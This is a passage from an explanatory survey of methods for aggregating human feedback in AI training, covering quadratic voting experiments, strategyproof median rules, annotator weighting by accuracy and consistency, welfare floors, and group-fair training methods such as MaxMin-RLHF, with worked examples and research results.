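Sharma, Kwon and colleagues tested quadratic voting on a question about AI behaviour in *Inclusive.AI*. They recruited 183 people who had disabilities, particularly visual impairments, or were from the global South, groups they considered underserved. Participants discussed how an image generator should respond to prompts such as "A nurse is helping a CEO", which can produce stereotyped pictures. They then voted on four proposals for updating the model.

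The researchers randomly assigned each person to either quadratic voting or a weighted ranking, and to either a group where everyone had equal tokens or one where 20% of people had 80% of the tokens. Each of the four combinations had 44 to 47 participants. The main statistical tests cover 102 of the 183 participants, whose average allocations were as follows.

| Voting method and tokens | Keep the current model | Use more information about the user | Track and apply user preferences | Add flags or tags to requests |
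|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 16% | 16% | 32% | 26% |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 9% | 15% | 34% | 26% |
| Ranked, equal | 15% | 25% | 32% | 21% |
| Ranked, 20/80 | 11% | 28% | 30% | 23% |

The rows add up to less than 100%, perhaps because some people left tokens unspent. The voting method had a statistically significant effect on allocations (p = 0.02), mainly because under quadratic voting people gave about 11 percentage points less to using more information about the user. The token distribution had no significant effect (p = 0.63). When the researchers allowed for an interaction between the two factors, the effect of the voting method was no longer significant (p = 0.11).

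Sharma and colleagues report that different configurations produced different winners, but tracking user preferences received the largest average share in all four groups. Both findings can be true, because an average of people's percentages doesn't account for how many tokens each person had. For the same reason, the test of token distribution shows that people divided their tokens in similar ways, but it doesn't rule out that unequal tokens affected who won.

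Participants rated quadratic voting about 0.4 points fairer on a five-point scale (p = 0.04), but rated it lower for participatory democracy and civil liberties. With so many scales, a few differences of this size could arise by chance. People with equal tokens were nearly a full point less worried about unexpected outcomes, a larger difference than the one in fairness.

The team later ran a similar experiment, reported in *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), in which 114 people in the United States voted on how a language model should interpret a video of a presidential debate. The proposal to provide more specific facts received the largest average share in all four groups, from 33% to 43%. Equal tokens raised participants' ratings of political equality by about 0.8 points, but average satisfaction was highest in the group that combined quadratic voting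 with unequal tokens, at 4.17 out of 5, compared with 3.89 to 3.96 in the other groups. Neither experiment independently measured how much people cared about each proposal, so the results can't show whether quadratic voting captured strength of preference better.

### Why averages invite exaggeration

All these methods give people some reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose five contributors each state, on a scale from 0 to 10, how cautious a model should be, and their true ideals are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean and the median are both 5. If the developer uses the mean, the person who wants 8 can report 10 and raise the result to 5.4. On a scale with no upper limit, that person could report 23 and bring the result to exactly 8.

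This tactic doesn't move the median. Reporting 10, or 1,000, leaves it at 5, and reporting a number below 5 moves it further from 8. The economist Hervé Moulin studied rules of this kind for single-peaked preferences, meaning each person has an ideal point and likes outcomes less the further they are from it on either side. With such preferences, nobody can gain by misreporting their ideal point when the median decides the outcome.

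Wojtowicz and colleagues use a general test for whether a rule is strategyproof. Other people's reports leave each person with a menu of possible outcomes, and under a strategyproof rule an honest report always produces that person's favourite outcome on the menu. Suppose four people report 2, 4, 5 and 6, and the fifth person's true preference is 8. The median gives the fifth person a menu from 4 to 5, and an honest report produces 5, the closest available outcome to 8. The mean gives a menu from 3.4 to 5.4, but an honest report produces only 5, so the person can get a better outcome by exaggerating and reporting 10.

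Rescaling stops people from gaining influence by multiplying all their scores, but they can still misreport individual scores. Someone who values three answers at 10, 8 and 0 and fears that the second will win can report 10, 0 and 0. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, no normalisation is immune to lying if it respects unanimous preferences and gives nobody dictatorial power. The post says that the group's search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense".

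Developers can avoid the problem by collecting only a vote for one answer or the other on each prompt. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this is strategyproof under two conditions: extra votes for an answer never make it less likely, and a person's welfare is the sum of their gains and losses on separate prompts, as in the impact model from the previous section. People can't exaggerate because a vote doesn't record how strongly they prefer an answer, and voting for the answer they like less never helps them. They might have a reason to lie if they cared about how answers fit together, such as whether their tone is consistent.

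A random dictatorship discourages lying in an even simpler way. Your report matters only if the lottery picks you, and then the system does what you asked for. The developer must set everyone's chances before seeing any reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show that, under their assumptions, a single trained model can give everyone the same expected welfare as the lottery, either exactly or as closely as the developer wants.

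Pooled training matches this lottery only if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, and people with mild preferences sometimes don't. Comparisons limit exaggeration but don't eliminate it, because someone who would honestly pick the direct answer 73% of the time can pick it every time and so count as much as someone who feels strongly.

### Medians in preference training

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how a labeller can gain by lying when a developer learns a separate reward for each person and adds them up. In one example, two labellers judge two responses that differ in two features, say accuracy and brevity. The first labeller cares only about accuracy and the second only about brevity. Response A scores ½ on both features, while response B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on brevity. If both labellers are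 honest, A wins by 1 to ¾. If the first pretends to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, their brevity scores cancel out and B wins by ¾ to ½. The first labeller's welfare rises from ½ to ¾, and the second's falls from ½ to 0. The researchers also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeller can destroy almost all the achievable welfare under an existing method of this type.

Preventing lies completely can also greatly reduce average welfare. They prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible average welfare, or 1% with 100 labellers. The proof builds on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result on voting. It reduces strategyproof rules to those that always follow one person and those that only choose between two fixed options. The chosen person may want what everyone else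 hates, and the two fixed options may be worthless to everybody.

Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is therefore meant to be approximately strategyproof. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of reward parameters that makes a person's labels most probable. The developer calculates one for each labeller, with a margin of error, and takes the median across labellers separately for each feature. The developer then trains the model to do as well as possible under the least favourable medians within the margins of error.

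With high probability, the most that labeller i can gain by lying is roughly proportional to

κᵢ × √(d/n),

where d is the number of features, n is the number of labels per person, and κᵢ is larger when that person's comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours poorly. Four times as many labels from each person halve this bound. The loss in average welfare is at most roughly proportional to

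√(d/k) + κ* × k × √(d/n),

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best behaviour. The first term shrinks as the developer adds labellers, but the second grows. Doubling the number of labellers without increasing the second term takes four times as many labels from each person, or eight times as many in total.

These guarantees assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer can adjust every feature independently within fixed limits. The example with accuracy and brevity breaks the second assumption, because more of one means less of the other. When that assumption holds and data are unlimited, the best model raises or lowers each feature according to the sign of its median parameter, which amounts to a majority vote on each feature.

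A majority vote maximises average welfare only if taking strength of preference into account wouldn't reverse the result. The welfare guarantee therefore relies on the median approaching the mean as the number of labellers grows, which is plausible if preferences are spread evenly around a centre. But if four fifths of people have a parameter of 1 and the rest have 10, the median stays at 1 and the mean at 2.8 however many people take part.

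Some researchers have proposed payments that make honest feedback worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think these are often impractical. Their method avoids payments but needs a record of who gave each label, which pooled training doesn't keep.

### What a random dictatorship can lose

A random dictatorship is exactly strategyproof, but it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. Suppose 99 contributors each gain 1 point from a direct answer, and one gains 1,000 points from a cautious one. Always answering cautiously produces 1,000 points. A random dictatorship answers directly 99% of the time and produces an average of 108 points, while tossing a coin between the two answers would produce about 550.

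The loss can be just as large when everyone cares equally. If 100 people each value a different favourite format at 1 point, the same second choice at 0.9 and every other format at 0, choosing the second choice gives everyone 0.9. A random dictatorship never chooses it, and gives each person an average of 0.01.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, whatever the lottery weights, some set of preferences reduces the welfare from a random dictatorship to an arbitrarily small fraction of what is achievable. They then measured the loss in four datasets, giving everyone the same chance of selection. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a question, where 1 means unanimity and 0 means an even split.

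| Dataset | Share of achievable welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Who should receive a kidney | 15.7% | 0.66 |
| Preferred chatbot responses (Community Alignment) | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Where to send donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Whom a self-driving car should spare | 41.8% | 0.41 |

The losses were far from total, and they were smaller where people agreed more. Welfare here means the gain over choosing at random. In the 60/40 case with equally strong preferences, a random dictatorship loses 80% of the welfare that majority rule provides. It gives people their preferred answer 52% of the time on average, compared with 60% under majority rule and 50% under a coin toss. That case has a margin of only 0.2, so the losses in real disagreements that close could be much larger than the table suggests.

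When people's choices were highly consistent, however, welfare varied less from person to person under a random dictatorship than under pooled training or the rule that maximised total welfare.

The percentages depend on comparing strength of preference between people, the problem normalisation was meant to solve. The researchers estimated each person's preferences from their choices with a Bradley–Terry model, which treats consistent choices as a sign of strong preferences. Differences in how carefully people label can therefore look like differences in how much they care. For example, a careless labeller with strong preferences would look almost indifferent. If such errors were common, the true losses could be larger or smaller than those in the table.

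## Extra weight for knowledge and consistency

A dermatologist and a student may both label the mole prompt, and pooled training counts their labels equally. Whether the dermatologist's label should count more depends on what the developer wants the labels for. Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*.

In the extension model, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases its staff have no time for. They should answer as the staff would, and the staff can overrule any label they disagree with. In the evidence model, annotators tell the developer something it doesn't know, such as whether a dose is safe or whether a community finds an expression offensive. In the authority model, annotators' choices give the developer a reason to act whether or not the choices are correct, because of who the annotators are.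 Coyne compares these annotators to a "mini-legislature". He doubts that a lone annotator could have this authority. The group would have to be a random or representative sample of the public, and the developer would probably have to agree to be bound by the group's choices.

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | What could justify extra weight | What disagreement suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the developer's judgment | People who judge as the staff would | Agreement with the staff | Someone misread the policy |
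| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Accuracy | Someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Correcting for recruitment, or skill at predicting the community | The community is divided |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | A moral argument, such as protecting a minority | People want different things |

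Coyne writes more about selection than about weights, so the third column is partly an extrapolation from his account. He accepts a single majority label for the first two rows but rejects it for the third, where the split is what the developer wants to learn. Under the authority model, he treats majority rule as a starting point that is most defensible when people who lose one vote can win others. The 40 contributors who prefer cautious answers never win, so the case for majority rule is weak for them.

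Some combinations of roles are incoherent. For example, a developer that hires annotators for agreeing with its staff can't also claim that the public made the decision. OpenAI made no such claim for InstructGPT, which Coyne classes as extension. But OpenAI's instructions asked contractors to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without specifying whose idea of harmless to use. One contractor could have applied company policy and another their own conscience. If OpenAI had weighted contractors by how often they agreed with each other, it would have given more weight to those who read the instructions the way most others did.

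### The best weights when there is a right answer

The case for unequal weights is strongest when annotators give evidence about a fact. Suppose three people independently judge whether a claim about moles is true. The first is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%. With equal votes, the majority is right if all three are right (32.4% of the time), if the first and exactly one other are right (43.2%), or if only the other two are right (3.6%). The total is 79.2%, so the developer would do better to ask the first person alone.

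The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights in 1982. As *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) restates their result, a judge who is right with probability p should have a weight proportional to

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

The formula follows from multiplying odds. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, a vote from the first judge makes an answer 9 times as likely as its rival, since 0.9/0.1 = 9. A vote from either of the others multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When the first judge disagrees with the other two, the odds favour the first judge's answer by 9 to 1.5 × 1.5, or 4 to 1. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which gives a weighted vote.

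The weights here are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first judge, who is right 90% of the time, outweighs the other two combined and so decides every case. The other two have no influence, even though their weights are positive. It would take six judges who are each right 60% of the time, all voting together, to overrule the first. When there are only two judges and both are better than chance, the better one always decides, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) shows. Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, according to *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025), and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the opposite answer.

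The result depends on three assumptions, each of which can fail: that one answer is correct, that judges make errors independently, and that the developer knows how accurate each judge is.

Suppose ten judges with an accuracy of 0.6 all rely on the same website and so always vote alike. Together they provide no more evidence than one of them would, but their combined weight of 4.05 exceeds the first judge's 2.20. The group therefore always follows them, and its accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. *A Law of Large Numbers for Weighted Majority* discusses such cases, in which adding voters need not make the majority more accurate.

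Accuracy is also hard to measure. On a ten-question test, about 5% of people whose true accuracy is 0.6 would get at least nine questions right, and the developer would give them at least five times the weight they deserve. Anyone who got all ten right would have an estimated accuracy of 1 and an infinite weight. The developer can shrink extreme estimates towards the average, but has to choose how much.

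### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Developers often have no answer key for testing annotators. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates people's accuracy and the correct answers together. A simple version starts by treating the majority label on each item as correct. It scores each annotator against those labels, recalculates the labels with more weight on the annotators who scored well, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. In the notation of *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021), slightly simplified, the two steps are

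answer to item i = the y that maximises p(y) × ∏ⱼ p(label from j | y, wⱼ)

reliability wⱼ = the w that maximises p(w) × ∏ᵢ p(label from j | answer to i, w).

The products run over the people who labelled item i and over the items that person j labelled. The reliability wⱼ is usually a confusion matrix, a table of how often person j gives each label for each correct answer, so it captures bias as well as accuracy. If an annotator flags every dangerous mole but also many harmless ones, their "harmless" label is strong evidence and their "dangerous" label is weak evidence.

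The method can work well when questions have correct answers. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with five expert and seven mediocre annotators. With three labels per item, Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7% of the correct labels and majority voting 85.4%. With a slightly different mix of annotators, whose chance of error depended on the correct category, the advantage grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 percentage points, because a confusion matrix, unlike a vote count, can represent such errors.

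But the method measures only how often people agree, not how often they are right. Suppose the 100 contributors label 80 factual prompts, on which everyone is right 90% of the time, and 20 prompts that ask them to choose between a direct and a cautious answer, on which they always split into the same groups of 60 and 40. Each of the 60 matches the majority label on 72 + 20 prompts, or 92%, and each of the 40 on 72 + 0, or 72%. If the method uses a single accuracy estimate for each person, their log-odds weights are 2.44 and 0.94. The 40's share of the total weight falls from 40% to about 20%, even though they are as knowledgeable as the 60.

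Because of this penalty, people who have often lost in the past can lose even when most people agree with them. Suppose that on one more prompt, 15 of the 60 side with the 40, so the cautious answer leads by 55 votes to 45. With the estimated weights, the direct answer wins by about 110 to 74.

In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) simulated the problem with 150 annotators, split 80/20 into a majority and a minority. They varied how many of 500 items divided the two groups, and gave each item five labels. As more items divided the groups, five standard methods, including Dawid–Skene and majority voting, became worse at recovering the minority's opinions but remained accurate for the majority.

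Their own method estimates a separate correct answer for each group and counts an answer as an error only when it differs from the one estimated for the person's own group. It recovered both groups' opinions much better, though it was still less accurate for the minority. Its estimates of how often each annotator answered carefully correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for the closest existing method. A group making up 30% of annotators needed five labels per item for 92% accuracy, while a group making up 10% would have needed more than 15. On real ratings, the method improved predictions of politeness judgments but made no significant difference for offensiveness.

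The remedy requires the developer to know, or guess, which groups matter. The problem also remains within each group, because someone who disagrees with their own group still looks careless.

If the aim is to learn how a population's views are divided, a developer may not need to rank people by reliability. For *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025), Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes. They used up to 20 people's answers to predict how the other 19 had responded. On a five-point scale, a trained model needed about 44% fewer people than a simple averaging method to predict equally well. With yes-or-no answers, it had almost no advantage. The researchers attribute the gain to information in the ratings that averaging discards.

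For prompts that mix facts and values, Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions. The dermatologist would get extra weight on whether the suggested diagnosis is plausible, but not on how bluntly an assistant should give it. Coyne acknowledges that the developer must still decide how much each question counts towards the final score, and suggests asking again which of the three models suits that decision.

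### People who disagree with themselves

The 40 would pass a different kind of test. If the developer showed them the same prompt a month later, they would choose the cautious answer again. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) gives the example of ice cream, where nobody expects people to agree on the best flavour, but each person's answer should be fairly stable. A systematic review in *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that work on language data seldom reports whether annotators give the same labels over time. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran observe in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (2023) that most such work assumes labels are stable, although human judgments rarely are.

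Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in the PRISM dataset and in PluriHarms. One PRISM participant rated the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100, and 16.7% of the ratings of prompts with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points. That figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, which one researcher had judged equivalent.

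For their main result, the researchers used a less direct measure. They had AI models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm, then calculated

inconsistency = variance of a person's ratings within a theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings drawn at random.

A ratio near 1 means that someone's ratings vary as much within a theme as across the whole dataset. The half of annotators with lower ratios gave harm ratings that averaged 13.19 points higher than the other half's. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators, who classified a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators flipped the classification for 18.6% of prompts.

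The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, although the abstract presents them as the shift that filtering causes. Dropping one half moves the average by only half the gap, about 6.6 points. The 18.6% may combine two counts, since an appendix lists 17 flipped prompts when only the more consistent half votes and 11 when only the less consistent half does.

The ratio itself is a bigger concern, because it doesn't test whether people repeat their answers. Suppose two privacy prompts are harmless and three are dangerous. One annotator rates the harmless ones at 10 and the dangerous ones at 90, and another rates all five at 90. The second annotator has a ratio of zero and looks perfectly consistent, while the first looks inconsistent even if they would give the same ratings next month. Some of the annotators with high ratios may draw finer distinctions within a theme, which could also explain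 why they rate fewer prompts as very harmful.

A developer who filtered by this ratio would therefore make the labels stricter without knowing whether stricter labels were better. Checking the demographics of the remaining annotators probably wouldn't reveal the change, since background and political views explained almost none of the variation in the ratio. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train any reward models, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or reweighting would improve them.

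Repeating identical items is a better test. They recommend showing each annotator 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For a $5,000 project with five annotators, they estimate that 5% repetition would cost $250. The method suits professional annotators better than the public. PRISM participants gave an average of 18 comparisons each, so adding 15 to 20 repeats would roughly double their work.

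Even a good retest doesn't always justify a lower weight. Suppose 20 of the 100 contributors answer at random, and the other 80 split 60/40. The random answers add 10 labels to each side, so the result is 58 to 42. Removing them restores the 60/40 split and discards no one's preference. But someone who picks the direct answer 75% of the time may have a mild preference for it. Over many labels, that person adds only half as much to the direct answer's lead as someone who picks it every time. If the developer also halves their weight for inconsistency, it discounts their mild preference a second time.

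People can also correct their own mistakes. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators labelled how pairs of sentences were logically related, explained their labels, and later reviewed their own and one another's. Agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after they rejected some of their own labels, and to 0.69 after peer review. Items still had an average of 1.28 different labels after peer review. Self-review is safer for questions of value because nobody loses a label they still stand by, while peer review can remove an honest minority opinion along with the errors.

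Disagreeing with other people therefore justifies a lower weight only if the question has a factual answer. Inconsistent answers from the same person matter for questions of value too, because they suggest that the label may not record a stable preference. But people sometimes change their minds for good reasons, and no country tests voters for consistency. If contributors have authority, a developer should improve the question or offer a "don't know" option before lowering anyone's weight.

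### Whether AI feedback needs anonymity

All these schemes violate anonymity, as any unequal weights do. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that this may be acceptable for AI feedback, though not in an election. Some evaluators have more experience or better ratings than others, and some are influenced by others, so their judgments aren't independent. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether the democratic norms for voting also apply to AI.

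The answer depends on the contributors' role. When they supply evidence about facts, insisting on anonymity reduces accuracy from 90% to 79% in the example, which harms users who get wrong medical advice. Unequal weights don't deny anyone a say they are entitled to, because the annotators are only helping the developer find something out. When contributors represent the public, the reason for treating their ballots alike is that the contributors speak for people who will have to live with the result, much as in an election. A later section discusses whether knowledge could entitle anyone to a greater say even then, which is an old question in political philosophy.

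Independence matters when feedback is used as evidence for a fact, so ten people who learned the fact from the same website should count as roughly one source. Preferences still count separately when they have a shared origin, so if the 40 all learned to value caution from the same family doctor, there are still 40 people who want a cautious assistant.

Unequal weights can still be impartial if everyone takes the same test. Swapping two people's ballots might change the result, but swapping their ballots and test scores together would not. The test also needs an impartial answer key. Biopsies could provide one for diagnosing moles, since their results don't depend on anyone's preferences. But any key for how cautious an assistant should be would reflect somebody's preferences, as the validation sets discussed earlier do.

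## Rules that protect outcomes instead of fixing weights

A developer can decide what outcome each group is owed and let the weights follow from that decision, instead of setting the weights first and accepting whatever outcome they produce. Suppose 60% of users belong to group A and 40% to group B, and there are three possible answers to the mole prompt. X bluntly states the likely cause, Y states the likely cause and then lists warning signs, and Z says little beyond "see a doctor". Assume for now that a point of welfare means the same for everyone.

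| Answer | Welfare of each A | Welfare of each B | Average over everyone | Worse-off group | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 30 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery: 60% X, 40% Z | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 | 24 |

The average is highest for X, which gives B nothing. Maximin, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off group, selects Y. So does the Nash product, which multiplies the groups' welfare together. Raising B from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising A from 9 to 10 adds 11%, so the rule gives more weight to gains for worse-off groups but still counts gains for the others.

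The lottery in the last row is a random dictatorship, so it never picks Y, which is nobody's favourite. It gives A the same 6 points as Y does and B one point less. Pooled training would not pick Y either. If people always choose the answer that is better for them, X beats each of the others by 60 to 40 and has the highest Borda score. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring compromises that no group strongly objects to, but here it doesn't pick Y because the labels don't record that Y is worth half as much to B as Z is.

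The average, the Nash product and maximin all belong to one family. If a and b are the welfare of A and B, the developer can maximise

(0.6 × a^p + 0.4 × b^p)^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the average. As p approaches 0, the rule becomes a version of the Nash product that takes group sizes into account, and as p falls toward negative infinity, it becomes maximin. Y scores higher than X once p drops below about 0.88, so even a slight preference for equality is enough to favor Y.

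### What a floor does to the weights

A welfare floor is a minimum that the developer guarantees to a person or group before maximising the average. Suppose B must get at least 4 and the model can vary its answers. The best mix is 20% X and 80% Y, which gives B 0.8 × 5 = 4 and A 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. The lottery would also have given B 4, but A only 6.

A planner with no floor could accept the same mix if B had more weight. The planner would have to be indifferent between X and Y, since otherwise one of them would be better than any mix. With A's weight at 0.60 and B's at w, indifference means

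0.60 × 10 = 0.60 × 6 + w × 5,

so w is 0.48 instead of 0.40. Each member of B then has 1.2 times the weight of each member of A.

| Floor for B | Best mix | Welfare of A | Welfare of B | Average | B's weight | Weight of each B relative to each A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% X | 10 | 0 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 4 | 20% X, 80% Y | 6.8 | 4 | 5.68 | 0.48 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 100% Y | 6 | 5 | 5.60 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 1.2 to 1.8 |
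| 6 | 80% Y, 20% Z | 4.8 | 6 | 5.28 | 0.72 | 1.8 |

Raising the floor from 4 to 5 lowers the average by 0.08, which equals B's extra weight. Raising it past 5 requires using Z, which lowers the average by 0.32 per point. If mixing is possible, maximin uses Y 91% of the time and Z 9%, which gives both groups 5.45.

By protecting an outcome, the developer therefore chooses unequal weights indirectly. A floor sets the minimum B gets, and the weight B needs to reach it depends on everyone's preferences. If Y were worth only 5.5 to A, for example, the same floor of 4 would require a weight of 0.54. Fixed weights leave what B gets to depend on everyone's preferences. They are also a clumsy way to reach a target, because a small change in weight can change the outcome a lot. In the original example, B gets nothing if its weight is just below 0.48 and gets 5 if it is just above.

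Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version for any number of people, using the impact model described earlier. If person n starts with weight wₙ, a floor raises it to

wₙ + ηₙ, where ηₙ ≥ 0 and ηₙ × (n's welfare − n's floor) = 0.

The second condition means people who end up above their floor get no extra weight. For people exactly at their floor, ηₙ is the rate at which the best achievable total falls as that floor rises. Maximin is the special case in which everyone has the same floor, set at the highest level they can all reach together.

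The theorem assumes that the model can mix answers. Suppose Y gave both groups only 4. If the developer had to choose a single answer, maximin would still pick Y, but no set of weights would, because at least one of X and Z always has a weighted average of 5 or more. Tossing a coin between X and Z gives each group 5 on average, which is better for both than Y. B would still get a worthless answer half the time, and a floor on average welfare does not rule that out.

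A floor that is the same for everyone also satisfies anonymity. If a member of A and a member of B swapped ballots, the extra weight would move with the ballots and the result would stay the same. Anonymity rules out weights assigned to particular people in advance, but a rule can still give extra weight to whoever turns out to need it.

Wojtowicz and colleagues apply the theorem to other guarantees as well. One, called public spirit, lets people bear a loss if the gain to society is large enough. With a parameter γ between 0 and 1, a person accepts a change if

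(1 − γ) × their own loss ≤ γ × the gain in average welfare.

If the outcome moves from Y to X, each member of B loses 5 points and the average rises by 0.4, so B would accept the move only if γ were at least 0.93.

### Floors for 2,387 annotators

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested welfare floors on the 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. They set zero at the welfare that choosing responses at random would give. Some annotators fell below zero under pooled training, a random dictatorship and the utilitarian rule, which maximises total welfare, and welfare varied widely from person to person under all three. The researchers then added a floor to the utilitarian rule at three different levels. Nobody fell below the floor, but average welfare dropped, and it dropped further as the floor rose towards zero. A few people whose guarantees took effect caused most of this loss, because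 without any one of them the model could have moved back towards the utilitarian result. The pattern was similar when the researchers instead guaranteed that nobody would lose more than 5% of the most they could have gained.

The paper plots these distributions but doesn't report how many people each rule harmed or how much each floor lowered average welfare. The plots therefore support the direction of the trade-off but don't help a developer decide whether it is worth making.

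The floors also may not have protected the right people. The researchers had about 57 comparisons per annotator to estimate preferences on 15 features. A floor takes effect for the people whose estimated preferences are furthest from everyone else's, and among thousands of noisy estimates, some of the most extreme will be errors. When the researchers let the value of each feature follow a curve instead of a straight line, the new estimates of individual welfare correlated with the old ones at 0.79. That is close enough for conclusions about the whole group, but some of the people who need protection under one set of estimates probably wouldn't under the other.

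### Training for the worst-off group

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what their rules would do but didn't train a language model with them. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) built maximin into training in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They prove that a single reward model leaves each group with a shortfall compared with a model trained for that group alone. The minimum shortfall grows as the group gets smaller and its preferences more distinctive. They call this an impossibility result, but their method also produces one model for everyone, so it can't give every group its ideal either. In the example with X, Y and Z, maximin gives B 5.45, although B could get 10 from Z.

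The method requires a record of which labels came from the same person, but not of which group that person belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The developer then assigns each annotator to the group whose reward model gives the highest probability to that annotator's labels, refits each reward model on its group's labels, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. This is a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard way to estimate hidden categories.

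Training the language model is also a loop. At each step, the developer calculates each group's average reward under the current model, finds the lowest, and updates the model to raise it, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. Once another group has the lowest average, the updates switch to that group.

In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced short, positive ones. This conflict was easy to resolve because a single review can satisfy both preferences.

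In a larger test, they used GPT-4 to simulate annotators with two sets of preferences and trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model. The clustering step sorted every simulated annotator correctly by the fourth round. GPT-4 also judged, from each group's point of view, how often each trained model's answers beat the original model's.

| Training, with ratio of majority to minority | Reward model accuracy: majority | Reward model accuracy: minority | Win rate: majority | Win rate: minority |
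|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

With twice as many majority annotators as minority ones, the single reward model already predicted the minority's choices no better than chance. MaxMin-RLHF seems to have helped the minority without hurting the majority. But it appears to have learned from equal numbers of annotators in each group, so the fairest comparison is the 1:1 row, where the minority gained 8 points. That is about four of the 50 test prompts and could easily be chance.

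In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested what happens when the worst-off group is also small. If each group has a separate reward model, that model learns only from the group's own labels, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. If a minority supplies 100 of 10,000 labels, the bound is ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead gives the groups' reward models a shared layer, trained on everyone's labels, and keeps only the final step separate.

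They compared the two methods on film reviews and school maths problems, again with simulated preferences and with the groups known in advance. In the maths task, the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority mainly wanted elaborate, step-by-step ones. The figures are the minority's average scores, and higher is better.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews: MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews: shared layer | Maths: MaxMin-RLHF | Maths: shared layer |
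|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Maximin training on the groups' true preferences scored about 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on maths, so both methods fell well short. On reviews, the minority did worse under MaxMin-RLHF as its share of the data shrank. Maximin ignores group size in principle, but a small group still loses if it supplies too few labels for the developer to learn what its members want. The shared layer reduced this problem on reviews, where both groups liked concise answers. On maths, it helped when the minority was 10% of the data or less, but did worse than MaxMin-RLHF at 15% and 20%. Mukherjee and colleagues nevertheless describe their method as consistently better. Perhaps borrowing the majority's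 labels helps only until the minority has enough of its own.

According to *MPO* (2025), MaxMin-RLHF also has practical drawbacks, because balancing competing objectives makes training unstable and fitting several reward models takes a lot of compute. There is still little evidence from real disagreements. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also finds that averaging underserves minority groups, but it uses controlled preference data and fixed groups, and leaves tests on production data to future work.

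### Tiny groups, group boundaries and a common scale

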